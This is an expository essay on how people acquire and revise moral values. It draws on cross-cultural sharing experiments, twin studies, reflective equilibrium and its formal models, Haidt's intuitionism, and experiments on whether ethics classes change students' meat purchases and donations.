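*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on how much societies differ. The 255 adults and 833 children who took part came from eight societies, including the cities of Phoenix, Berlin and Pune, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania. Each person could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an anonymous person from their own community.

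About 54% of adults in Phoenix shared, compared with about 20% of the Shuar and the Hadza. In seven of the societies, adults then watched two videos, one of someone saying it was right to share and one of someone saying it was right to keep both rewards. They were asked which was more correct. Adults who chose the video in favor of sharing had been more likely to share. Regardless of their own view, adults had also been more likely to share if they lived in a society where more people chose that video.

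House and colleagues take this as evidence that social norms affect what people do, beyond the effect of their personal beliefs. But participants gave their opinions after making their choices, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. If so, a society's opinions partly reflect how its members had already behaved.

As the children got older, their choices became more like those of local adults. The correlation began to appear at about age 8 and was clear by about 10. In Pune and on the Pacific island of Tanna, however, older children shared less than adults did. Adults in both places were almost evenly divided about which choice was correct, which may have made it harder for children to learn what people expected of them.

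In six of the societies, the researchers also tested how children responded to a norm they had not heard before. Before choosing, some children watched a video of a local adult saying that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong. Others heard the opposite, or heard that both choices were OK. Children shared more after hearing that sharing was right and less after hearing that it was wrong. In most of the societies this effect became clear between the ages of 6 and 8, but in Phoenix and Berlin it was already there at 4. A statistical model in which children's responsiveness developed the same way everywhere fitted the results better than one in which it developed differently in each society.

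These results suggest that children everywhere become willing to follow norms, even when it means giving something up, and that their culture supplies the norms. The evidence that this willingness grows with age is modest, because it grew only for the generous video, and that increase was only just distinguishable from no change. House and colleagues also suggest that the youngest children in Phoenix and Berlin may simply have been doing what an adult seemed to want.

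An earlier study by House, Silk and colleagues (2013), *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, tested 326 children and 120 adults in six societies and found that young children were more generous than those in middle childhood. The later experiment did not find this decline, perhaps because the recipient was absent. A four-year-old may give something to a child sitting opposite her because she feels for him or wants to play with him, and neither motive depends on a norm.

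A child can follow a local norm without having adopted it as her own value. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports an experiment in which German children aged 6 to 9 were more likely to share when an adult told them to share as they thought they should than when the adult told them to share as they wished.

### Moving to a new place

Researchers can study people who move between groups to see whether they keep their old values or adopt those of the new group. The Hadza often move between camps, and some camps are more cooperative than others. Schroeder and colleagues describe a study in which researchers followed people as they moved and repeatedly asked them to contribute to a common pool. The amount that others in the current camp gave predicted a person's contribution better than the amount that person had given before.

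Their values may have changed with each move, or they may have adjusted only their behaviour. Schroeder and her colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in a study of 99 children aged 9 to 11 from the Boston area. The children first divided 13 quarters between themselves and a child from their own neighbourhood. They then saw a slideshow of an unfamiliar neighbourhood where people did either helpful things, such as cleaning off graffiti, or harmful things, such as spraying it. Finally, they divided another 13 quarters with a child from that neighbourhood.

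Children who had seen the unpleasant neighbourhood typically gave 5 quarters to a child who lived there, while those who had seen the pleasant one gave 6, even though nobody in the slideshow gave away money. The children also inferred behaviour they had not seen, such as whether people there would keep a package delivered to the wrong house.

But the children's own views about whether such behaviour was acceptable did not change. When the researchers later asked for help with a dull task, how much the children helped depended on what they thought of their own neighbours, not on which slideshow they had seen. So children can adapt to a new place in minutes without adopting its values. However, nearly all of them already disapproved strongly of littering and keeping other people's parcels, so the researchers had little variation in moral views to study.

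People keep some of their home country's habits when they move abroad. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries left more tickets unpaid, although none of them faced a penalty. Then the city gained the power to take away their special number plates, and violations fell by about 98%. The diplomats had brought different norms, but a credible punishment quickly overrode most of the difference.

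Migrants who settle permanently tend to move towards the values of their new country. In 2012 Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart compared Muslim migrants in Western countries with people in their old and new countries. On matters such as gender equality and sexual morality, the migrants' views were roughly midway between the two. But some migrants may already have differed from their neighbours before they left, and might even have left for that reason.

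Children of migrants provide a better test because they did not choose to move. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli studied women born in the United States to immigrant parents. These women were more likely to work if their parents came from countries where more women worked, and they had more children if their parents came from countries with larger families. All of them lived under American laws and looked for jobs in the American economy, so conditions in their parents' countries cannot directly explain the differences.

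Their parents may have passed on values by example, by talking about what a good mother does, or by praising some choices and criticising others. The study does not distinguish between these possibilities, and whether a woman works is only an indirect sign of what she thinks is right. Migrant parents also pass on their genes, so even a lasting resemblance between families and their country of origin does not prove cultural transmission.

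### Twins and adopted children

Twin studies are the usual way to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in some value, and both kinds of twins have equally similar experiences, then genetic differences probably account for part of the variation in that value.

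The simplest calculation uses two correlations, which measure how alike the twins in each pair are. Suppose that the correlation for attitudes to authority is 0.6 in identical twins and 0.4 in fraternal twins:

| Source of variation | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Genes (heritability) | 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) | 40% |
| Shared upbringing | 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 | 20% |
| Everything else, including measurement error | 1 − 0.6 | 40% |

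If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values, the calculation overestimates the influence of genes. But people also tend to marry someone with similar politics, which makes their fraternal twins more alike genetically. This makes some of the genetic influence look like the effect of upbringing.

In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 twin studies of 17,804 human traits and found an average heritability of 49%. The heritability of political values is about 40%. Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported in 2014 that genes played a part in political ideology in each of five democracies, no matter how researchers measured it.

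The results for moral values are less consistent. In 2017, Kevin Smith and colleagues found little evidence that the importance people give to broad moral concerns, such as fairness, loyalty and purity, is heritable. People's answers also changed considerably over time. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates later reported strong heritability for the same concerns, using a statistical method that measures what several related answers have in common. The results may differ partly because questionnaires measure moral values poorly. Random error in people's answers makes heritability look lower than it is.

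Adoption studies offer evidence about upbringing without comparing two kinds of twins, because genes cannot easily explain any resemblance between adopted children and the parents who raised them. In 2021 Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. They found that parents had influenced most of the political attitudes measured, both through their genes and through the environment they provided. The genetic influence was largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the influence of upbringing was largest for egalitarianism and for whether people placed themselves on the left or the right.

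The influence of family and genes also changes with age. Hatemi and colleagues found in 2009 that the family environment explained much of the similarity in teenage twins' political attitudes, while genetic influence appeared only in early adulthood, among people who had left home. Living with their parents may keep young people's opinions more alike.

### A genetic objection to learning accounts

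Critics use these findings to object to accounts such as shard theory, in which a person's values come from a few simple innate rewards and a great deal of experience. Twin studies often find that shared upbringing has little lasting effect, but critics argue that children who grow up in the same home would end up much more alike if their values came mostly from experience. Genetic influence also often grows as children get older, when on such accounts it should fade as experience builds up. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin, for example, found that genes accounted for more of the variation in children's helpfulness at 7 than at 2.

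The heritability of moral values is a good argument against the view that everyone starts out the same, but a much weaker one against learning, because it does not show how genes affect values. Genes could do so by affecting what a person finds rewarding. If a girl's genes make other people's distress unusually painful for her to watch, she will learn more from each quarrel that ends in tears, and her genes will have influenced her values through reinforcement.

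The same reasoning explains why heritability can grow with age. Someone with a temperament that suits strict religious rules may grow up in a secular home and never meet anyone who follows such rules. As an adult she can choose her friends and books, and she may find a way of life that appeals to her. Her genes then affect which culture she learns from. Shard theorists accept that values are partly heritable and say their theory is about how genes come to have this influence.

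Heritability also applies only to variation within a particular population at a particular time. If honesty has a heritability of 40%, genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in honesty among the people in the study. It does not mean that 40% of a person's honesty came from their genes and 60% from their surroundings.

Heritability within a society doesn't explain differences between societies. The biologist Richard Lewontin illustrated this in 1970 with the example of a handful of mixed seed, part of it sown in rich soil and the rest in poor soil. The plants within each plot grow in the same conditions, so their differences in height are due to genes, but the difference in average height between the plots is due entirely to the soil. Similarly, genes could explain why one person in Phoenix is more generous than another, while culture could explain why people in Phoenix share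 more than the Shuar.

Changes over time show how large the effect of culture can be. In 1958, 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021, 94% approved. Genes cannot have changed enough in 63 years to explain this. Yet at any time during those years, twin researchers could have found that attitudes to such marriages were partly heritable, because genes may influence how readily someone accepts a new norm.

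Twin studies rely on differences between people, so they can measure very little about a moral belief that a culture has persuaded nearly everyone to hold. Most people today think slavery is wrong, though many people accepted it for much of history. So few now disagree that researchers could hardly estimate the heritability of this belief. Society's influence on the belief would not appear in the results either, because twins grow up in the same society.

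## How can reasoning rebuild a person's moral framework?

People may reason about the values they already have. They notice that two of their beliefs conflict, or that a rule they accept would allow something terrible, and they change their minds about one or the other. This could explain how some people who grew up among slave owners came to think slavery wrong, which would be hard to account for if people only absorbed the values around them.

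In the best-known account of this process, a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgments to each other until they cohere, a state called reflective equilibrium. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the idea in the 1950s to explain how people justify rules of logic. John Rawls named it and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

### Adjusting principles and judgments

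On Rawls's account, a person starts with moral judgments she is confident about. She sets aside any she made when she was upset or frightened, or when she stood to gain from the answer. Then she looks for a principle that would explain the rest, and checks for cases where it conflicts with her judgments. When she finds a conflict, she can revise the principle, apply it to fewer cases or give up the judgment. She continues until she has no reason to change anything.

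The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes judgments as the moral views a person actually holds, and principles as possible ways to represent those views. Judgments can be general too, such as the belief that everyone deserves respect.

Equilibrium requires more than consistency among a person's beliefs. Someone who thinks that stealing is wrong and that parents should feed their children has consistent beliefs, but neither supports the other. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some of the person's beliefs must also support or explain others, and a new case may upset the equilibrium at any time.

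A person could also reach equilibrium by making their prejudices consistent. Suppose a man believes that women should not vote, and explains this with the principle that only people who can reason well should vote. His judgment and principle fit together. In 1979 Norman Daniels argued that people should aim for a wide reflective equilibrium, which also includes rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about people and society. The man would then have to consider the evidence about how well women reason.

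### Choosing between charities

Suppose a woman has always followed ordinary moral rules, such as those against killing and stealing. She wants to give £10,000 to charity, and finds one charity that would save two lives with the money and another that would save five. Her rules don't help her choose, because neither gift would break them. So she adopts the principle that she should always do the most good, and gives to the second charity.

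But her new principle also applies to situations that her old rules already covered. Philosophers often discuss a surgeon with five patients who will die unless each gets a different organ. A healthy patient has come in for a check-up, and his organs would save all five. If the surgeon could kill him in secret, the principle would require it, but the woman is certain that this would be wrong.

She has several options:

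| What she could do | What it would cost her |
|---|---|
| Accept that the surgeon may kill the patient | She gives up one of her most confident judgments |
| Use the principle only when she gives to charity | It still tells her to steal from her employer if a charity would do more good with the money |
| Do the most good she can without killing or stealing | She has to explain why these rules come first, and whether they would still hold if a million lives were at stake |
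| Follow whichever rules would do the most good if everyone followed them | She has to explain why she should follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good |
| Drop the principle | She no longer has a way to choose between charities |

She might also argue that killing the patient would not do the most good, because people would stop going to hospital if surgeons killed patients. But that makes the killing wrong only because someone might find out, and she probably thinks it would be wrong even if it stayed secret.

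Many people would choose the principle of doing the most good they can without killing or stealing. With this principle, she can keep her judgment about the surgeon and still choose the second charity. But if she also thinks it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, she has to revise the principle again, because it forbids diverting the trolley.

### Is this like refactoring?

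People can reorganise their moral principles much as programmers refactor a program, which means reorganising its code without changing what the program does. For example, a shopkeeper who has separate rules against hiding defects, exaggerating discounts and inventing customer reviews might replace them with one rule against deceiving people for profit. She would make nearly all the same choices as before, but the new rule is easier to remember and covers tricks she hasn't thought of yet.

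The comparison with refactoring fails when a person changes her mind about particular cases. A programmer runs tests after refactoring, and different results usually mean she has made a mistake. Judgments about cases also test moral principles, but a person may decide that the judgment was wrong rather than the principle. A slave owner who refactored his principles but kept all his judgments would have tidier principles that still justified slavery.

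### Scoring a set of moral beliefs

Philosophers have usually described reflective equilibrium loosely, so it was hard to tell whether the method would work. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns it into a model that a computer can run.

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical connections between them. A simulated person accepts some of the sentences, which are her commitments. She also has a theory, which consists of one or more principles from the same list. The model scores her commitments and theory together:

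score = (α_A × account) + (α_S × systematicity) + (α_F × faithfulness)

Account measures how well the theory fits her current commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness measures how many of her original commitments she has kept, and adding new ones does not lower it. The weights α_A, α_S and α_F add up to 1 and determine how much each criterion matters.

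If N is the number of sentences, leaving out their negations, the criteria are:

account = 1 − (misfit / N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences the theory implies)²

faithfulness = 1 − (original commitments lost / N)²

The misfit goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by less for each sentence that the theory implies but she has not accepted. Because of the squares, one failure adds only a small penalty, but each further failure adds a larger penalty than the last.

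Suppose the woman starts with four commitments: donors should choose the charity that saves more lives, a hospital should use a scarce drug where it saves the most lives, a lifeboat should go to the larger group first, and the surgeon must not kill his patient. The principle of doing the most good implies the first three and contradicts the fourth.

If she adopts the principle and accepts the killing, she loses one original commitment, so her faithfulness is 1 − (1/5)², or 0.96. If she adopts the principle but still condemns the killing, her account is 0.96 instead. If she rejects the principle and treats her four commitments as separate rules, her systematicity falls to 1 − (3/5)², or 0.64. (The four rules imply five sentences, because they also imply that the principle is false.) All the other criteria have a value of 1. Her total score depends on the weights, given here in the order account,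 systematicity, faithfulness:

| What she does | 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.02, 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the principle and accepts the killing | **0.996** | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| Adopts the principle but condemns the killing | 0.986 | **0.996** | 0.980 |
| Rejects the principle | 0.802 | 0.802 | **0.993** |

Beisbart and colleagues used the first set of weights in their own examples, and with those weights she does best to accept the killing. If account and faithfulness swap weights, she does best to live with the contradiction. If systematicity has very little weight, she does best to reject the principle.

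So the model shows what she is trading off, but she still has to decide how much each criterion matters. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights are part of the method, depend on the topic or are up to each person. They add that critics who call reflective equilibrium too conservative may be right for some weights but not others.

The model also makes it too easy to add exceptions. If the list included the principle "do the most good you can without killing anyone", it would get a perfect score, because the model counts principles without measuring how complicated each one is. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list, but then someone has to decide which principles are too complicated.

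### What the simulations found

The simulated person alternates between picking the theory that scores best with her current commitments and picking the commitments that score best with that theory. Her score can never fall, and she stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually.

In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person starts with five commitments. Two rival principles each imply some of them, but she can't hold both principles. She first adopts one principle, then adds a commitment it doesn't cover as a second principle. She later drops this second principle to simplify her theory, and finally gives up the commitment itself because her theory no longer supports it.

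If she changes her theory and commitments one at a time, she may miss a better combination that she could reach only by changing both together. This was rare in the original tests. In 500 runs with random starting commitments, 95% ended with the highest possible score, as did 88% of another 500 runs with random weights. Of these best-scoring results, 75% in the first set and 65% in the second also met a stricter standard, which requires the theory to imply all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

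In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants over a much wider range of topics and weights. The model did less well. According to their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, about 76% of the original model's end points had the highest possible score, compared with 33% to 73% for the variants.

Another chapter, *Consistency*, reports how often the models removed contradictions. When the starting commitments were consistent, the original model kept them consistent about 96% of the time. When they contradicted each other, about 54% of its end points still contained a contradiction. In the two variants without squares, contradictions always disappeared if account had more weight than faithfulness, and never did if it had less. Freivogel and Cacean concluded that the results depended too much on the setup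 to say which model was best overall.

People who start with different values may also end up with different ones. Another test of the model simulated pairs of people who started with different random commitments about the same topic. When each person in a pair could reach only one fully coherent result, the two agreed about a quarter of the time. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a separate model in which every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

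These tests of the method do not show that people reason this way. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) take the method's popularity as a sign that it suits how many philosophers like to think. Other people may rarely look for principles.

### Comparing cases without a theory

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described a simpler kind of reasoning, which they call consistency reasoning, in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012). A person compares two cases that she judges differently and looks for a morally relevant difference between them. If she can't find one, she has a reason to change one of her judgments, even if she has no principle that covers both cases.

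Peter Singer's argument about a drowning child is a famous example. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid ruining their clothes, but many of them think it is fine not to spend the price of those clothes on saving a child in another country. Someone might explain the difference by saying that only she can save the child in the pond, while many people could help the child abroad. She can test this explanation by imagining other people standing around the pond and doing nothing. If she thinks she would still have to wade in, the number of people who could help doesn't explain why she judges the cases differently.

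Campbell and Kumar argue that feelings and motives, like beliefs, can be inconsistent. A man may be furious when someone beats a dog but feel nothing when someone treats a pig just as badly. On their account, deliberately comparing the two cases works together with quick emotional reactions, so his anger about the dog may extend to the pig. This would help explain how reasoning can make people care about something new, which a purely logical exercise might not do.

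However, he could also become consistent by caring less about dogs. He can see from the comparison that something has to change, but not what. A clever person who doesn't want to change can usually find some difference between two cases and persuade himself that it matters.

### Learning by imagining

Both methods rely on judgments the person already has, such as the woman's certainty that the surgeon must not kill his patient. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) offers an account of where such judgments come from and why they might deserve some trust.

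Railton compares moral learning to how a rat learns a maze. The rat's brain builds a map of the maze, and while the rat rests, the cells that represent places become active again in sequence. Some sequences follow shortcuts the rat has never taken, so it seems to explore new routes without moving. Railton thinks children build a similar model of other people. A child can better predict what her brother will do if she represents what he wants and feels, not only how he affects her. This also lets her work out how an action would affect everyone involved.

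Empathy gives her a reason to care about the result. Railton cites brain-imaging studies in which receiving a mild electric shock and imagining someone else receiving one activated partly overlapping brain regions. But feeling bad about someone's pain doesn't always lead people to help. Those who mainly become distressed themselves are more likely to withdraw when helping would require a sacrifice, while those who feel concern for the other person are more likely to help.

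One of his examples is a study of "independent vegetarians", children who refuse to eat meat although their families eat it, some from about the age of 6. They are more likely than children from vegetarian families to say that they want to reduce animal suffering. They can't have copied their refusal to eat meat from their parents, who are also unlikely to have praised them for it at first. They might have got the idea from a friend or a book, though, so the study doesn't show that they worked it out by themselves.

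Railton also relies on experiments in which babies seemed to prefer a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill over one that pushed it down. That evidence now looks weaker, because babies chose the helper only about half the time in a much larger replication by 37 laboratories, published in 2024.

If Railton is right, an intuition may draw on far more experience than a person can put into words. The woman may have learned something important about trust and harm even if she can't explain why the surgeon must not kill his patient. That would be a reason to give faithfulness more weight in Beisbart and colleagues' model.

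But intuitions are only as good as the experience behind them. Railton notes that children absorb their society's prejudices by about the age of 6, and that even children from groups that others look down on often learn the negative stereotypes about their own group. He argues that people can unlearn prejudice through wider experience, especially by working with members of other groups towards a shared goal. He suggests that this is why attitudes to gay people changed so quickly once more of them came out. Someone who reasons only from her existing judgments could miss what such experience would teach her.

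### Would any learner need moral philosophy?

According to shard theory, people end up with many separate values. One shard theorist has argued that any learner with several values, whether human or artificial, will need something like moral philosophy in new situations.

The argument starts with someone like the woman choosing between charities. Her values formed in situations where she could hurt people or take their things, so they don't help her decide where to give. A new value, such as doing the most good, would help, but it would also affect what she does in familiar situations, and she already cares about not killing people. So she has a reason to look for conflicts between the new value and her old ones before committing to it. When she finds one, she can change the new value, limit where it applies or reject it. The shard theorist thinks this is how people arrive at refined versions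 of utilitarianism, such as the view that we should follow whichever rules do the most good.

If this is right, learners, and not only philosophers, use reflective equilibrium to extend their values to new situations without losing what they already care about.

In the same discussion, a critic replied that learners don't do this automatically. An artificial agent might apply its old values to a new situation in a way that seems absurd to us, and never notice a problem. It could be unsure about the facts but never about its values. The critic thinks people question their values partly because they evolved social instincts for following norms and pushing back against them. The shard theorist asked why evolution would have favoured this style of reasoning. It may not have needed to, if people evolved to argue with one another about norms and then came to use the same ability on their own values.

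Others asked where such reasoning would lead. The shard theorist agreed that an agent that cared only about making paperclips wouldn't come to care about people by thinking carefully about what makes an ideal paperclip. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that reasoning leads every learner to good values.

The argument that moral philosophy would be useful to someone with several values is convincing. The claim that everyone with several values will practise it is less convincing, because people can apply different values in different parts of their lives. A man may be generous to his neighbours and ruthless in business for forty years without comparing the two.

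### Is there a coherent system to find?

According to the proposal that people learn values mainly through language, moral philosophers are looking for a coherent system that doesn't exist, because moral concepts grew out of thousands of years of conversation and nobody designed them to fit together. Trying to turn them into one system is like trying to write a grammar that explains every oddity of English. The only complete grammar would be a list of everything English speakers say.

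This is a good reason to doubt that the woman will ever find a principle that fits all her present judgments. But reflective equilibrium doesn't require one, because she can change her judgments as well. People might be able to make a coherent system even if one doesn't already exist.

She can also improve her values without completing a system. If she notices that she excuses lies from her friends that she would condemn from strangers, she can correct this without a theory of honesty. An incomplete system can still help her, just as an incomplete grammar helps people correct their sentences. The same author accepts that human values are highly compressible, meaning that a short description can capture much of their content.

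Partial coherence has its own risk, though, because by removing one conflict she may create another that she doesn't notice. Unlike the simulated person in Beisbart and colleagues' model, who can check every sentence on a short list, a real person can't check everything she believes.

### Thomas Clarkson's essay

In 1785 the University of Cambridge held a Latin essay competition on whether it is right to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a 25-year-old graduate preparing for a career in the Church, entered because he had won a prize the year before and wanted another.

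He described what happened next in his 1808 history of the abolition of the slave trade. He knew little about the subject, so he read the papers of a dead slave trader, spoke to people who had been to the West Indies, and bought a book by the Quaker campaigner Anthony Benezet. He had expected to enjoy writing the essay, but what he read upset him so much that he could hardly sleep.

After Clarkson won the prize, he rode to London and could not stop thinking about his essay. He tried to persuade himself that it was false, but the more he considered his sources, the more he believed them. Near Wadesmill in Hertfordshire, he got off his horse and sat down by the road. It occurred to him that if the essay was true, someone ought to end the slave trade.

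Clarkson gave up his career in the Church. In 1787 he helped found the committee that led the campaign against the slave trade, and he spent years riding around the country to collect evidence from sailors. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Clarkson kept campaigning against slavery until shortly before he died in 1846.

By his own account, reasoning changed his life. He already believed that cruelty was wrong, and he came to believe that the slave trade was monstrously cruel. These beliefs conflicted with his plans, and he tried but failed to resolve the conflict by rejecting the evidence. He had spent weeks imagining what enslaved people went through, so his account also fits Railton's view.

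Clarkson's account is weak evidence about how people acquire values. He published it 23 years after the essay competition, when the campaign against the slave trade had succeeded and he had good reason to give its story a memorable beginning. He may have remembered one moment by the road more clearly than months of gradual change. Other people also influenced him. Peter Peckard, who set the essay question, opposed the slave trade, and the Quakers who were already campaigning against it soon gave Clarkson help and approval.

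He also doesn't describe ever having thought slavery was right. He may have learned the facts about something he would always have condemned, and then decided it mattered more than his career. The other students who entered the competition had presumably also read about the slave trade, and some must have argued against it just as firmly, but they didn't give up their careers to end it.

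## Does moral argument change what people value and do?

Clarkson believed that an argument had changed his life. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that this seldom happens to people who reason alone. He thinks people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, and that when they change their minds, it is mostly because of other people.

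### Judging first and finding reasons later

Suppose a woman hears that a colleague has been reading his wife's diary. She disapproves at once, without noticing any steps in her thinking. Haidt calls this a moral intuition. If someone asks her why it was wrong, she looks mainly for reasons that support the judgment she has already made.

A friend might then tell her that the wife had talked about suicide and the husband was terrified. In Haidt's model, this changes her mind more by giving her a new intuition, sympathy for the husband, than by its logic. The friend's opinion may also sway her without any reasons, since people tend to agree with people they like. Haidt called his theory the social intuitionist model because so much of the persuasion happens between people.

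In Haidt's model, people can sometimes change their moral judgments through private reflection. The woman might imagine being the husband and so arrive at the new intuition by herself. She might also reason her way to a conclusion that goes against her intuition, but Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has energy to spare for thinking. If the intuition is strong, she may state the conclusion she reached by reasoning but still feel as she did before.

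So a seminar that persuades its students would not refute Haidt. But if he is right, an argument should have little effect unless it stirs a new feeling, and people should seldom change their minds by thinking on their own.

His best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, on holiday. They enjoy it, keep it secret and use two kinds of contraception. Most people say this was wrong. When an interviewer points out that the story rules out their reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child, many keep their judgment and admit they can't explain it. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding.

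Critics reply that these people do have a reason and the interviewer was wrong to dismiss it. For example, driving home drunk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, because somebody might have been. Stanley and colleagues (2019) found that people judged harmless taboo violations more severely after the researchers drew attention to harms that could have happened but didn't. But people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. *Reasons or rationalizations* therefore proposes a stricter test, in which people must also come up with the reason themselves and apply it consistently to other cases. Few people passed, and some were still dumbfounded.

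Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber accept much of what Haidt says about solitary thought but are more hopeful about discussion. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason*, they argue that people are poor at criticising their own arguments but reasonably good at judging other people's. A good argument could therefore spread even if hardly anyone would have reached its conclusion alone.

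Some evidence suggests that private thought can also affect a judgment before someone makes it. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that people who thought about reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas became more sensitive to moral norms. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, so the kind of reasoning that had this effect is unclear.

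### Meat in the philosophy class

The best tests of moral argument took place in ordinary university classes. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect on what students ate, while Cokelet and Singer expected them to buy less meat.

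For one week, about half of the students studied the ethics of eating meat. They read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that factory farming makes animals suffer a great deal and that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify supporting it. Then they discussed the argument in small groups for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film at home that included footage from factory farms. The other students did the same kind of work on charitable giving.

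About a week later, all the students received an anonymous questionnaire. Among those who had studied meat, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. To leave out most snacks, they looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99. The share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. Only one student seems to have turned vegetarian. Most of the change came from many students buying somewhat less meat, and it showed no sign of fading over the several weeks the researchers could follow well.

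A second measure was what students bought with a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. In both groups, 10% of those who used the voucher chose food without meat or fish. But two-thirds of the vouchers went unused, and the results were compatible with a difference of about 6 percentage points in either direction.

It was also unclear what had worked. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. A third of the students in these groups had watched the whole film, and another quarter part of it. Those who saw all of it were more likely to condemn eating factory-farmed meat, but perhaps they watched because they already disapproved. Even among students who hadn't watched the films at all, 38% of the meat group condemned it, compared with 27% of the charity group.

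Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel suspected social influence was the most likely cause, followed by the film and then rational argument. His co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part. The psychologist Nina Strohminger, who was not an author, warned that another nudge might reverse the effect.

### With the film and without it

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) tried to separate these explanations. This time all 730 students in the analysis read and discussed Rachels's article. About half first watched the film in class. For the rest, the teaching assistants tried to keep the discussion relatively unemotional. Most of the assistants were not vegetarians.

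These are the main results of both studies, with purchases under $4.99 left out:

| Students | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, meat | 43% afterwards | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity | 29% afterwards | 52% | 52% |
| Follow-up, with film | 35% before, 51% after | 51% | 37% |
| Follow-up, without film | 37% before, 56% after | 50% | 47% |
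| Follow-up, not in the courses | Not asked | 52% | 53% |

The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions. It also did not make them more willing to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Of the students who saw the film, 36% made the pledge, compared with 41% of those who did not see it. This is some evidence against the view that arguments persuade people only when they arouse strong feelings.

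Meat purchases, however, fell sharply only among students who saw the film. The small fall among the others could easily have been chance. When the researchers included cheaper purchases, the fall among students who hadn't seen the film, from 30% to 25%, was just large enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.047). They had purchase records for only 113 students in the courses, too few to say confidently how much the film added. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect from Haidt's model if the discussion changed what students said and the film changed how they felt about eating meat.

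In the follow-up, students bought less meat whether or not their teaching assistant was vegetarian. Classmates may have mattered more. In one discussion group 5% of students took the pledge, and in another 79% did. One assistant reported that before she could leave the room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

In a similar study, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the share of the students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the year. But in a later paper, Jalil's team reported that the class had reduced meat consumption for three years. Some of the students may have been thinking of their own health, so their choices are weaker evidence about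 whether moral argument changes behavior.

Philosophy courses can change opinions on other subjects too. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* compared students taking a moral philosophy course with students taking other courses. The philosophy students changed their views more, apparently because they trusted their intuitions less rather than because they deliberated more. Haidt's model barely covers this role for argument. A student who learns that intuitions can mislead may give up a judgment without acquiring a new intuition to replace it.

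### Reasons to give money away

The charity students in the first study also read an article, in which Singer argued that it is unethical to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the same money could save a child's life. The argument doesn't seem to have worked. Afterwards these students were slightly less inclined than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Perhaps they resented the criticism, or perhaps they now had a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up.

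Experiments on donations have produced mixed results. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020), 975 American adults decided how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to an effective charity if they won. Some first read an argument based on Singer's drowning child, with the added point that evolution may explain why people care less about those far away. Others read an appeal with a picture of one child in need, some read both, and a control group read neither.

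| What people read | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| The emotional appeal | $45.51 |
| The emotional appeal, then the argument | $43.94 |
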